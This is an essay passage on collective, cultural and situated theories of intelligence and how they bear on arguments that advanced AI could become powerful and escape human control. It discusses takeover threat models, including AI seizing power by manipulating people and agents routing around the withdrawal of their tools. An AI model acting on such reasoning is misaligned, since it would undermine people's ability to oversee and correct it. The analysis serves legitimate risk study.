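# Collective, cultural and situated accounts of intelligence, and what they imply for AI power and risk

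## The picture of intelligence as one powerful mind, and four ways of denying it

Much of the writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) treats intelligence as a general problem-solving ability inside one agent, either a person or a machine. In this individual-mind picture, agents can have more or less of the ability, there is no obvious ceiling on it near the human level, and having more of it brings more power. Traditions in anthropology, psychology, economics, philosophy and feminist theory reject all or part of this picture. They locate intelligence, or much of what people attribute to intelligence, in cultures, institutions, tools, environments, or the position from which someone comes to know a thing. The disagreement matters for AI because the best-known arguments that AI could be dangerous developed alongside the individual-mind picture, and it is an open question how much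 of them would still hold without it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sets out this picture in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He argues that humanity owes its dominance to the ingenuity of its brains, not to its muscles or teeth. In his view, brains are responsible for complex social organisation and for the accumulation of science and technology, and brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Brains come first in this causal order, and society follows. Bostrom also recommends peer review, better journals and better tools for collaboration as ways to raise "collective intelligence", but on his account these improve something that individual brains started.

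### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument that tied this picture to machines is older, and comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagines a machine that far outdoes every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people had to make.

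Good attached a condition that later quotations sometimes drop. The machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", in the fuller quotation that opens the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He still wanted it built soon, and his abstract begins by stating that human survival depends on its early construction. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

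In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's passage into numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Good's reasoning supports the last premise by induction. If each system can build a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed margin, enough generations will produce AI++. Chalmers acknowledges assuming that intelligence exists and that amounts of it can be compared across very different systems.

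Some vocabulary has settled since Good wrote. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly any cognitive task a person can do. Some writers use a stricter definition. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding defines AGI as a machine that can do any cognitive task at least as well as any human, a standard that no single human meets. A superintelligence is an AI, or a system of AIs, that far exceeds human performance in nearly all areas that matter. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) observed in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* that this breadth is essential, because machines have long outperformed people in narrow domains such as arithmetic and chess. An intelligence explosion now means rapid growth in AI ability that comes from AI improving AI.

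A large language model is a statistical model that developers train on huge bodies of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer and act. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, and today it usually has a language model at its core. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and language models do. But most of the information in them comes from text that people wrote for one another. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) even calls every parameter of such a model a compressed residue of communication. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and others conclude that a large model is more like a library or a market than a mind.

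### A risk argument in five steps

Writers who fear that people could lose control of AI differ over details, but a standard version of their argument runs like this:

1. AI systems will come to exceed people in general problem-solving.
2. Greater problem-solving ability brings greater power over the world.
3. The advance may be fast, leaving little time to notice and correct mistakes.
4. The systems may pursue goals that do not match ours.
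5. So people may lose control of their future.

Writers usually support step 2 by comparing humans with other apes. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and according to the publisher's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of humankind would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo calls his version the "second species" argument. He argues that intelligence gives humans more control over the world than any other species has, because it lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and that AIs may come to surpass people at both. His four premises are that people will build superintelligent AIs, that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with human ones, and that the AIs will gain control of humanity's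 future as a result. He claims there is a significant chance of this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

Speed is not one of Ngo's premises, so someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible can reject step 3, accept the rest of the list and still worry, though with more time to act. Ngo also states explicitly that the systems must have goals, which step 4 tends to leave implicit. Chalmers considered AIs that only answer questions or carry out set tasks. He thought they might be a useful first stage but would be unstable in the long run, since autonomous systems would probably arrive eventually.

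Wilks complained that Bostrom never explains why a superintelligence would be hostile to humans, or why a system able to override its programming would keep a fixed goal. The second complaint is somewhat persuasive. But step 4 doesn't require hostility, because a system that is indifferent to people and competes with them for the same resources would be enough.

### Ability and power

On one popular definition of intelligence, step 2 is nearly a truth of logic. The AI researcher Shane Legg defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a more intelligent agent gets more of what it wants by definition. A commenter on Ngo's report objected on these grounds that the link between being smart and doing well should remain an empirical hypothesis. Ngo defines intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks.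 He explained that he added "cognitive" so that a stronger body would not count as a better mind. On his definition, step 2 is an empirical claim that could be false.

Ability and power therefore need separate names. Ability is how well a system performs cognitive tasks, and power is how far it can bring about the outcomes it aims at, including when others resist. Power draws on ability but also on money, machinery, information, legal standing and allies. Vinding illustrates the difference with a competent head on a body that has no arms or legs. Faced with a lion, it can only think of the tools it would like to have. Wilks makes a similar point in reply to Bostrom's claim that events would seem to unfold in slow motion to a very fast mind. That may be true, Wilks says, but a fast mind reading a telephone directory still turns the pages with hands that move at normal speed.

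Chalmers draws the distinction more formally. He calls a capacity G self-amplifying if increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have G. Programming might be an example. Most other capacities H that people care about, such as doing science, making weapons, taking over the world or being happy, are not self-amplifying, so they will explode only to the extent that growth in G brings growth in H. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities will grow with G to make any explosion interesting, but he calls the extent of the correlation a substantive open question. He also distinguishes having a capacity from exercising it. A disaster, a lack of resources, a lack of motivation or active prevention could each stop a system from exercising a capacity it has.

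An AI's ability could turn into power in two ways. First, the AI could seize power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be extremely effective at planning, persuading and manipulating people, and inventing new technologies, including weapons. Second, people could give it power, as in Good's 1959 remark that they would hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines. An AI that is given power does not have to outwit anybody, and it may need much less ability than one that has to seize it.

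Tools complicate the first route. Vinding discusses a conversation in which one participant argued that an AI could more easily take over a technologically advanced society, because tools amplify the advantage of being cleverer than the competition. Vinding answered that everyone else in such a society would be more capable too, and that the AI would have more technology to master before it could prevail. Both effects are plausible. Which is larger depends on who owns and has access to the tools, and measuring the AI's problem-solving would not reveal that.

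### Superintelligence in one mind or many

People who fear superintelligence don't all imagine a single giant brain, though critics of the individual-mind picture often write as though they do. That description was more accurate in the 1990s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) allowed that a network of computers might qualify as a superintelligence but excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and do many things worse than one human brain. He noted, for example, that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

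By 2014 Bostrom had included groups in his account of superintelligence. Chapter 3 of his book, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises, distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and can be improved by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is in practice beyond humans, much as human thought is beyond other animals. The guide compares these forms to the ways a baker can be better, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* follows Bostrom in requiring that a collective superintelligence vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains, so existing firms and governments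 do not qualify.

Bostrom held that the three forms suit different tasks but that each could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Wilks found this odd, since faster processors alone had not improved the quality of AI. But Bostrom's claim is about what such a system could invent, and a research community that thinks a thousand times faster would presumably invent more.

The collective form works best on problems that divide into parallel parts, and its members lose time communicating. In the guide's example of a shop chain, an employee can react to someone stealing chewing gum as quickly as any individual would, but the organisation contributes only the procedures it worked out months before. Groups of AIs might avoid some of this delay, since they can exchange data much faster than people can talk.

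Ngo went further in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). He wrote that, from the point of view of chimpanzees, humans became a threat because millions of them went through cultural evolution together, since no single human was ever clever enough to take over the world. He argued that anyone who trains one AGI will likewise have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn, so we should assess the whole group. He thought such a group would probably be less single-minded than one equally capable AGI, because its members may want different things. But he allowed that competition among them could push the group towards dangerous behaviour, as competition among companies makes humans less safe for chimpanzees. In his view, whether the group would be more dangerous than the single AGI depends mainly on how developers train its members.

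So a risk argument can begin from many minds. Bostrom's argument, at least as Wilks reads it, still tends towards a single superintelligence that removes its rivals. Wilks asked why several superintelligences should not cooperate, since cooperation is itself a plausible mark of intelligence.

### Four separate claims

Evans and colleagues reject the idea of "a single, titanic mind" that improves itself until it reaches godlike intelligence, and they suggest that policies based on this idea aim to prevent a technology that may never exist. They also assert that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life rather than better brains, that human intelligence is already a collective property, and that intelligence is relational and has no single scale. These three claims rest on different evidence. A fourth claim, about knowledge, often accompanies them, and a person can accept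 any one of the four and reject the rest.

The historical claim is that human power came from accumulated culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that generations improved until no one person could have invented them alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's idea of a "collective brain" is a version of this claim. Vinding also makes it, listing upright walking, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain that can acquire culture among the things that let humans take over the world. The claim bears on step 2, because human history is the main evidence that problem-solving ability brings power. If human power came mostly from culture, the gorilla comparison is poor evidence about what one brilliant machine could do alone. But the role of culture is weaker evidence against the power of a million machines that start with humanity's written culture and learn from one another, which is why Ngo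 can accept the history and still worry. The claim may also bear on step 3, if culture takes time to accumulate however clever its contributors are.

According to the constitutive claim, thinking itself extends over tools and other people, so a person's notebook, instruments and colleagues can be parts of the thinking and not merely aids to it. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its part in the wider economy. They write that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. The claim matters for step 1, because saying that AI exceeds "people" leaves open whether the comparison is with a person alone or a person with a computer, a library and a research institute. An AI could surpass the first long before it surpassed the second. The claim does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Chalmers, one of the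 two philosophers who argued for the "extended mind" in 1998, wrote in his 2010 paper that technologically extended humans count as a kind of AI+ if they are intelligent enough.

The relational claim also bears on step 1, specifically on the word "general". If intelligence is the fit between a way of deciding and a particular environment, the question of whether one system is more intelligent than another is incomplete unless it names the environment. Vinding compares intelligence to a country's gross domestic product, a single informative number that sums up countless different things. Chalmers anticipated this sort of objection, and his argument from G and H does not depend on intelligence. It requires only a self-amplifying capacity and a dangerous capacity that grows with it. The relational claim can then challenge only whether the second capacity grows with the first, for example whether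 success at programming carries over to politics or war. That challenge bears on step 2 as well.

The epistemic claim is that every knower has a position and all knowledge is partial. It comes from feminist theory, and Donna Haraway gave it its best-known form in the 1980s. The claim applies to the word "ours" in step 4, because people in different positions want different things from AI and do not have an equal say in what its makers build into it. It also applies to step 1, because somebody has to choose the tests used to decide whether a machine has surpassed people. Finally, it raises a problem for a suggestion Wilks finds in Bostrom's book, that people should perhaps defer to a superintelligence's values because it would know more than they do. If every knower has a position, however much it knows, deferring to the machine would mean adopting its position, along with the limits on what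 it could know from there.

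## Thinking with tools, settings and other people, from the 1930s

The claim that tools and other people can be parts of a person's thinking has its roots in Soviet psychology. In the 1930s the developmental psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that every higher mental function appears twice in a child's life. The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, in the encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed*, paraphrases him as saying that each function is first a process between people and only later one inside the child. Pointing was one of Vygotsky's examples. An infant reaches for something too far away, and an adult takes the reach as a request and fetches the object. In time the child directs the gesture at the adult.

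Vygotsky's *Mind in Society* appeared in English only in 1978. Within a decade, researchers in several fields were working on situated cognition, the view that thinking depends on, or partly consists of, the thinker's body, tools and setting, and other people. They mostly took up Vygotsky's point that thinking begins in interaction with others. He also held that children learn to do alone what they once needed others' help to do, and that point matters at least as much when the learner is a machine.

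Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, used the situated view to criticise the AI research of her day. Planning programs worked out a sequence of steps and then executed it, and many researchers assumed that people act in the same way. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman filmed pairs of people trying to work a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system held a plan for each copying job and inferred the users' progress from the few actions it could register, such as the press of a button. It could not detect their talk or puzzlement, so if they misunderstood an instruction but happened to press the expected button, it went on to the next step. Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource and do not simply carry them out. A canoeist may plan a route down some rapids, but once in the water steers by the current and by skill. Her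 study is good evidence that a machine does badly when it can register so little of the situation, but she did not test one that could register more.

### How a navy team finds its position

In the summer of 1984 Hutchins, then a civilian scientist at a US Navy laboratory, talked his way onto the navigation bridge of a ship. He meant to study how individual sailors think in their normal surroundings. By the time he wrote *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he had come to treat the whole navigation team as the thinking system. Near land, the team has to fix the ship's position about every three minutes. Charles Bazerman describes the cycle in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996) on the book, and slightly simplified it runs like this:

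1. A sailor on the bridge announces the moment over the intercom.
2. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already identified. Each looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale, and reads off the landmark's direction as a three-digit number.
3. They report the numbers to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
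4. The plotter sets each number on a hoey, a kind of protractor, and draws a line on the chart through the landmark in that direction. The ship must lie somewhere on each line, so it lies where the lines cross.
5. Meanwhile another sailor measures and records the depth of the water.

Two lines are enough to give a position. The third is a check, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*. Three perfect bearings would meet at a point, and three good ones form a small triangle, so a mistake in any of them shows up as a triangle that is too large. The bearing taker doesn't need to know where the ship is and may think of a bearing as just three digits. Only the plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction. No single member of the team computes the ship's position. In a passage that Blomberg quotes in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Hutchins calls each person's step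 trivial and says that the steps, in the proper order, constitute the computation.

The instruments do much of the calculation. Hutchins's simplest example is a rule for speed. A ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes is making 15 knots, because a nautical mile is close to 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so each hundred yards covered in that time equals one knot. The rule doesn't work for 4,000 yards in seven minutes, so the navigator uses a nomogram, a sheet with printed scales for distance, time and speed. The navigator lays a straight edge across the known distance and time and reads the speed, about 17 knots, where the edge crosses the third scale.

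Hutchins thinks such tools change which skills a task requires, rather than amplifying the mind as people often say. A navigator who uses a nomogram gets no better at algebra, because its designer has already done the algebra. Lining up a straight edge instead takes skills that people are good at, such as matching patterns and handling objects. Hutchins borrows a parable from Herbert Simon, the economist known for the idea of bounded rationality, in which an observer watching an ant's winding path across a beach learns more about the beach than about the ant. Hutchins adds that people build their own environments.

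Seifert and Hutchins found that the teams they watched made errors at a surprisingly high rate but caught and corrected virtually all of them themselves. This was partly because of the order in which sailors are promoted. Novices start by gathering data and move up to processing it, so the sailor who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. Nobody appears to have planned this. Something similar happened when a breakdown disabled an important navigational instrument as a ship was entering harbour. The team tried one arrangement after another, rather chaotically, and settled into a new division of labour that worked well. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, argues that parts of it came from sailors adjusting to whatever their neighbours were doing, so the team was using the solution before any of its members knew what it was.

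Hutchins writes that two heads are not always better than one. His computer simulations of communicating networks also led him to conclude that more communication is not always better.

Navigation also supports only limited conclusions, because the calculation is not inherently collective. Seifert and Hutchins report that one person does the job alone most of the time, and that the ship needs a team only in restricted waters, where the work may exceed what any individual can do. The Navy divides the work because a sailor has only one pair of eyes and three minutes to complete each cycle. A machine without those limits could run the whole cycle itself.

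Blomberg raises a different doubt. He grants that the team computes something, but asks why anyone should call the computation cognition. He also points out that Hutchins makes several claims at once, including that such a team is a computational system, that an individual's thinking can include things outside the skull, and that the team as a whole can perceive, remember and have goals. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the others. The first is enough for a comparison between AI and human organisations, because what a navy crew can do near a harbour does not depend on whether the crew has a mind.

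### Arithmetic in markets, shops and schools

How well a person performs a skill may depend partly on the setting. Arithmetic is a convenient test, because a sum has the same answer on the street and in a classroom. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann published a study of five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil, with an average age of 11. The researchers bought things from the children and asked what they owed. The children got nearly every sum right at their stalls, but averaged 74% on the same arithmetic set as school-style word problems.

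In the 1980s, the anthropologist Jean Lave found a similar gap among supermarket shoppers in California, who rarely made mistakes when comparing prices in the shop but averaged in the high fifties on an arithmetic test. The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing in Keller and Bazerman's symposium, observes that Lave's shoppers abandon problems they cannot solve. This weakens her result, because the hardest sums are counted on the test but not in the shop. A street vendor with a customer waiting cannot abandon a sum, so the Brazilian result avoids this problem, though it rests on five children.

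In a much larger study published in *Nature* in 2025, *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi and 471 schoolchildren who had never sold goods. Undercover researchers asked the market children for unusual quantities. A researcher might buy 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, which comes to 37 rupees, and hand over a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the 201 children got each of three such transactions right by the second try, mostly in their heads. Only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test, although most had been at school when their class learned division. When researchers read similar divisions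 aloud, 3% succeeded.

The schoolchildren in Delhi had the opposite pattern:

| Task | Market children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Written division, school test | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, no story | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about buying vegetables, no paper, first try | 36% | 1% |
| Working out a sale, real for market children and pretend for schoolchildren | 85% | 10% |

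The two groups also used different methods. Many market children turned 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. Some schoolchildren worked out 24 × 8 by writing 24 eight times and adding, or by counting tally marks. Banerjee and colleagues tested several more ordinary explanations for the gap. Paying market children for correct answers made no detectable difference, and neither did rewarding schoolchildren with gifts. Encouraging the market children, or starting them on market problems, lowered their stress but did not improve their subtraction.

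Some skills did transfer, so "no transfer" is slightly too strong. The market children did well with their own goods at a new price (88%), and less well with two goods (69%). The schoolchildren averaged 96% on hypothetical sales when they had pen, paper and unlimited time, so they could apply school arithmetic to a market, but they could not do so quickly, in their heads, over several steps. The children were also not randomly assigned to markets or classrooms, and the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead.

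These results count against the idea that someone who has learned a skill in one place can use it anywhere. They don't rule out a general mental ability, since some children might still do better than others in both places, and the study was not designed to measure that. They also give little support to the idea that tools are parts of thinking. Although their arithmetic was tied to a setting, the market children in Delhi did almost all of it in their heads. During sales, none of them did written sums, only one used a calculator, and 2% had help.

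### The extended mind and its critics

The boldest version of the claim about tools comes from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Experiments by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showed that players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Suppose a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently.

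They generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle: if part of the world functions as a process that we would not hesitate to call cognitive if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

Their other case concerns belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the role for him that memory plays for her. They add a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook mistakenly gives 51st Street, so he goes there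 instead. On their account, the twins have different beliefs because their notebooks differ.

One objection is that Otto can lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that brains also fail sometimes, as in sleep or drunkenness, and that what matters is whether the resource is generally there when its owner needs it. Clark later listed rough conditions for such a resource. It must be reliably available and regularly used, its owner must trust it more or less automatically, and its contents must be easy to access. Library books and most web searches don't meet these conditions.

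Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of concluding from a thing's close interaction with a thinker that it is part of the thinking. The nerves that lead to a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa want a test of what makes a process cognitive, and they propose that it must involve "non-derived" content. The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because people agreed on what the marks mean, whereas Inga's brain states have meaning without any such agreement.

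Clark (2006) accepted that the fallacy had a useful name but denied committing it. In response to the demand for non-derived content, he pointed out that people can reason about sets by picturing overlapping circles. The circles get their meaning from convention, yet picturing them is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention explains how the circles on paper got their meaning, and that the mental image depends on the convention only historically, as mental images of cars depend on someone having invented the car. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind against the charge. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but hold that thinking spreads over a system only where the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means.

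Adams and Aizawa seem to be right that coupling alone proves little. But the parity principle also depends on what the outside process does, so the disagreement is about which similarities count. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

One of their supporting arguments is out of date. They held that the brain processes information differently from consumer electronics. Their evidence was that the brain can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car, while the devices cannot. Computers now do all three. They may do so differently from the brain, so the conclusion could still be true, but it needs other evidence.

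The outcome of this debate matters very little for the question of power, because both sides can agree that Otto needs his notebook to get to the museum.

### What dependence on settings implies for AI

Several people in this tradition expected AI to fail. Latour wrote in 1996 that readers of Hutchins would come to see the hopes for AI as "beautiful ruins in an old romantic landscape". The reasoning seems to have been that human thinking needs bodies, tools and company, and that a computer program would stay weak because it has none of these. But developers now routinely give language models web search, a place to run code, files for keeping notes and ways to message people. If ability depends on the setting, these additions should make the models more capable.

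Tools improve a model's performance, though by how much varies with the task. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o4-mini scored 92.7% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and 99.5% when it could write and run its own code. OpenAI warned readers not to compare the higher figure with the scores of models without tools. Hutchins raised the same issue about the nomogram, since a model that writes a program to search through cases is doing a different task from one that reasons its way to the answer.

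Tools helped less when a model had to deal with customers. In early 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Later that year Anthropic tried again with a newer model, better record-keeping tools and a requirement to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare, though it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the procedures and how much from the newer model. Still, the first month looks similar to the schoolchildren's results in the pretend market, in that skill at set problems did not carry over to selling things. A high score on such problems is therefore weak evidence of what a system could achieve in a business or a government.

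The lack of a body seems to matter less than many people assumed. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a language's vocabulary is a stock of ready-made abstractions, such as number words, that hardly anyone could invent alone but almost anyone can learn. A system that gets good enough at predicting text has to learn much of the structure behind it, including causal relations that many researchers thought no one could learn by passive observation. Lupyan and colleagues concede that models see vastly more language than any person does. They also say that the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, but so far they only predict how that comparison would turn out. Still, the abilities of existing models already show that a learner can learn a great deal without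 a body, provided that people with bodies have written down what they know.

The fact that models got their abilities from people does not mean they must keep depending on people to use them. Adams and Aizawa's point about cars applies here. Language models would not exist without human writers, but a trained model does not need the writers at hand when it answers. Vygotsky's account suggests the same thing, since the children he describes eventually manage without the adults. A model still needs others to supply whatever it did not take in during training, such as today's prices or the results of an experiment that nobody has run.

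Some social accounts of meaning lead to a conclusion about AI that can be mistaken for a limit on its power. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when a person talks with a language model, only the person can take on commitments, judge what is correct and answer for the consequences. Fenoglio says that this holds however capable the model becomes. If so, we can't use it to predict how capable models will become, and a system that is responsible for nothing can still do harm, such as emptying a bank account.

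The unit that safety testers examine does change, from the model alone to the model with its tools and memory. Two models with identical parameters can act differently, as Otto and his twin do, if one model has a false entry in its notes. Testing a model without the tools and memory it will have in use is like testing Otto without his notebook. The test may understate the complete system's abilities or fail to show how it will behave.

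Dependence also gives other people some hold over a system. Clark and Chalmers remark that taking away the external part of a coupled system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. An AI agent that relies on rented computers, a bank account and people to run its errands can do less if it loses access to the computers or the account, or if the people stop helping. This hold is weaker when the agent has alternatives. Hutchins's sailors lost an important instrument on the way into harbour, reorganised themselves and carried on, and an agent with several ways to reach the same result could do likewise. The people in a position to withdraw the tools may also have come to rely on the agent's work.

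## Intelligence as fit with an environment, from the 1950s

Herbert Simon also challenged the individual-mind picture. He accepted that people think with their brains, but argued that no one can judge how well they think without studying the environment they think in.

In the 1950s economists usually modelled a decision-maker as someone who knows every option, foresees every consequence and chooses whatever brings the most benefit on average. Simon objected that no living thing has the information or computing power to do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, one of his examples was chess, where a player who followed every line of play to its end to find the best move would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon wanted economists to study bounded rationality instead, meaning the rational behaviour possible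 for creatures with limited information and computing power in the environments where they live.

His main example of such behaviour was satisficing, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. A driver might take the first parking space she finds within five minutes' walk of the office. She may miss a better space round the corner, but she doesn't need to know where all the spaces are. How well this rule works depends on the town as much as on her. It works well on a quiet Sunday, but on market day she could drive around for an hour.

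Simon's example of an ant on a beach illustrates the same dependence, because the ant's winding path reflects the beach more than it reflects the ant. In 1990 he compared human rational behaviour to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of the task and the other is the computing ability of the person doing it, and nobody can explain how scissors cut by examining only one blade.

Simon was one of the founders of AI, and his work on bounded rationality didn't make him sceptical of it. In the 1950s he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote a program that proved theorems in logic. Machines have bounds too, if only because processing information takes energy. A modern chess program can't search the whole game any more than a person can, but it still beats every human player. Bounded rationality rules out a perfect machine, but it doesn't imply that the limit for machines is anywhere near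 the human level.

### Deciding on one good reason

From the 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed Simon's idea into the study of ecological rationality, in which researchers judge a way of deciding by how well it fits a particular environment. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown in many experiments that people use rules of thumb, or heuristics, which lead to predictable errors. Gigerenzer answered that a bias can be an advantage if it matches the environment.

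His best-known example is a rule called take-the-best, which he and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities has more inhabitants and knows a few facts, or cues, about each. The validity of a cue is how often it points to the larger city, among pairs in which one city has the cue and the other lacks it. The rule runs as follows:

1. Look up the cue with the highest validity.
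2. If one city has it and the other doesn't, stop looking. Otherwise go on to the next cue.
3. Choose the city that has the cue. If no cue separates the two cities, guess.

Here are two invented cities, with the cues in order:

| Cue | Validity | Northport | Southfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football team in the top league | 87% | no | no |
| Intercity railway station | 78% | yes | no |
| State capital | 77% | no | yes |
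| University | 71% | no | yes |

The football cue doesn't distinguish between the cities, so a person using take-the-best moves to the station cue, picks Northport, and never looks at the last two rows. A person who counted the cues in each city's favour, a method called tallying, would pick Southfield by two to one.

Which rule is better depends on how the cues relate to population. Suppose the four cues should be weighted 8, 4, 2 and 1. Northport then scores 4 and Southfield 3. With these weights, later cues can never add up to more than an earlier one, so ignoring them loses nothing. If the cues should be weighted equally, tallying is the better rule.

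In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested both rules against multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives each cue the weight that best fits the known data and adds up the results. They used 20 real data sets, on subjects such as school dropout rates, homelessness and the fertility of fish. Each method learned from half the items in a data set, then predicted which of two items scored higher. Guessing would have been right half the time.

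| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the old data best but predicted the new data worst. The usual explanation divides prediction error into bias, variance, and noise that no method can remove. Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average, across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. A method that always predicts 7 has no variance but usually a lot of bias. Regression has to estimate a separate weight for every cue, and with few examples those weights vary a lot between samples. Take-the-best needs only an order of cues, which is more stable, and the gain in stability can outweigh the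 loss of information.

This explanation fits the contest only loosely. Squared error can be divided into bias plus variance, but the contest counted only right and wrong answers, for which bias and variance combine differently. The researchers also reduced each numerical cue to "high" or "low", which threw away detail that regression could have used.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports other criticisms. Looking up two or three cues is quick only for someone who already knows how valid each cue is and has put the cues in order, and counting the cues looked up leaves out that work. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues found that standard machine-learning methods, which were not in the original contest, did as well as take-the-best. They also doubted that people go through cues one at a time. If the brain processes many cues in parallel, ignoring most of them saves little time.

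A later comparison supports Gigerenzer's general point better than it supports any one rule. For nearly every data set it covered, some simple method predicted well, but no simple method did well on all of them. This leaves open how a person or a machine picks the right rule for a given environment. An agent that could do so reliably across many environments would have something close to the general ability that the individual-mind picture describes.

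The win over regression also depended on having little data. With more examples, variance shrinks, and a method that uses all the available information can catch up. So the result is weak evidence that a machine trained on vast amounts of data would gain nothing from its complexity. It is more relevant to problems with few precedents, such as a war between nuclear powers, where a very capable AI might do no better than an experienced diplomat with a simple rule.

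### The no-free-lunch theorems

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert gave the idea of fit a mathematical form in the no-free-lunch theorems. In 1996 he proved that, averaged over every possible problem, all methods of learning from labelled examples perform equally well on unseen cases. In 1997 he and William Macready proved a similar result for search methods, which look for the best point of a function by trying one point after another.

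A small example shows why the result for learning is true. Suppose there are three kinds of mushroom, red, brown and white, and each is either edible or poisonous. There are eight possible ways to assign the labels. If the red and brown mushrooms turn out to be poisonous, two assignments remain, one in which the white mushroom is also poisonous and one in which it is edible. Someone who expects the white mushroom to be like the others is right in one of these and wrong in the other, and so is someone who expects it to differ. Any predictor, however clever, therefore averages 50% across the two. The same is true whatever the first two labels are.

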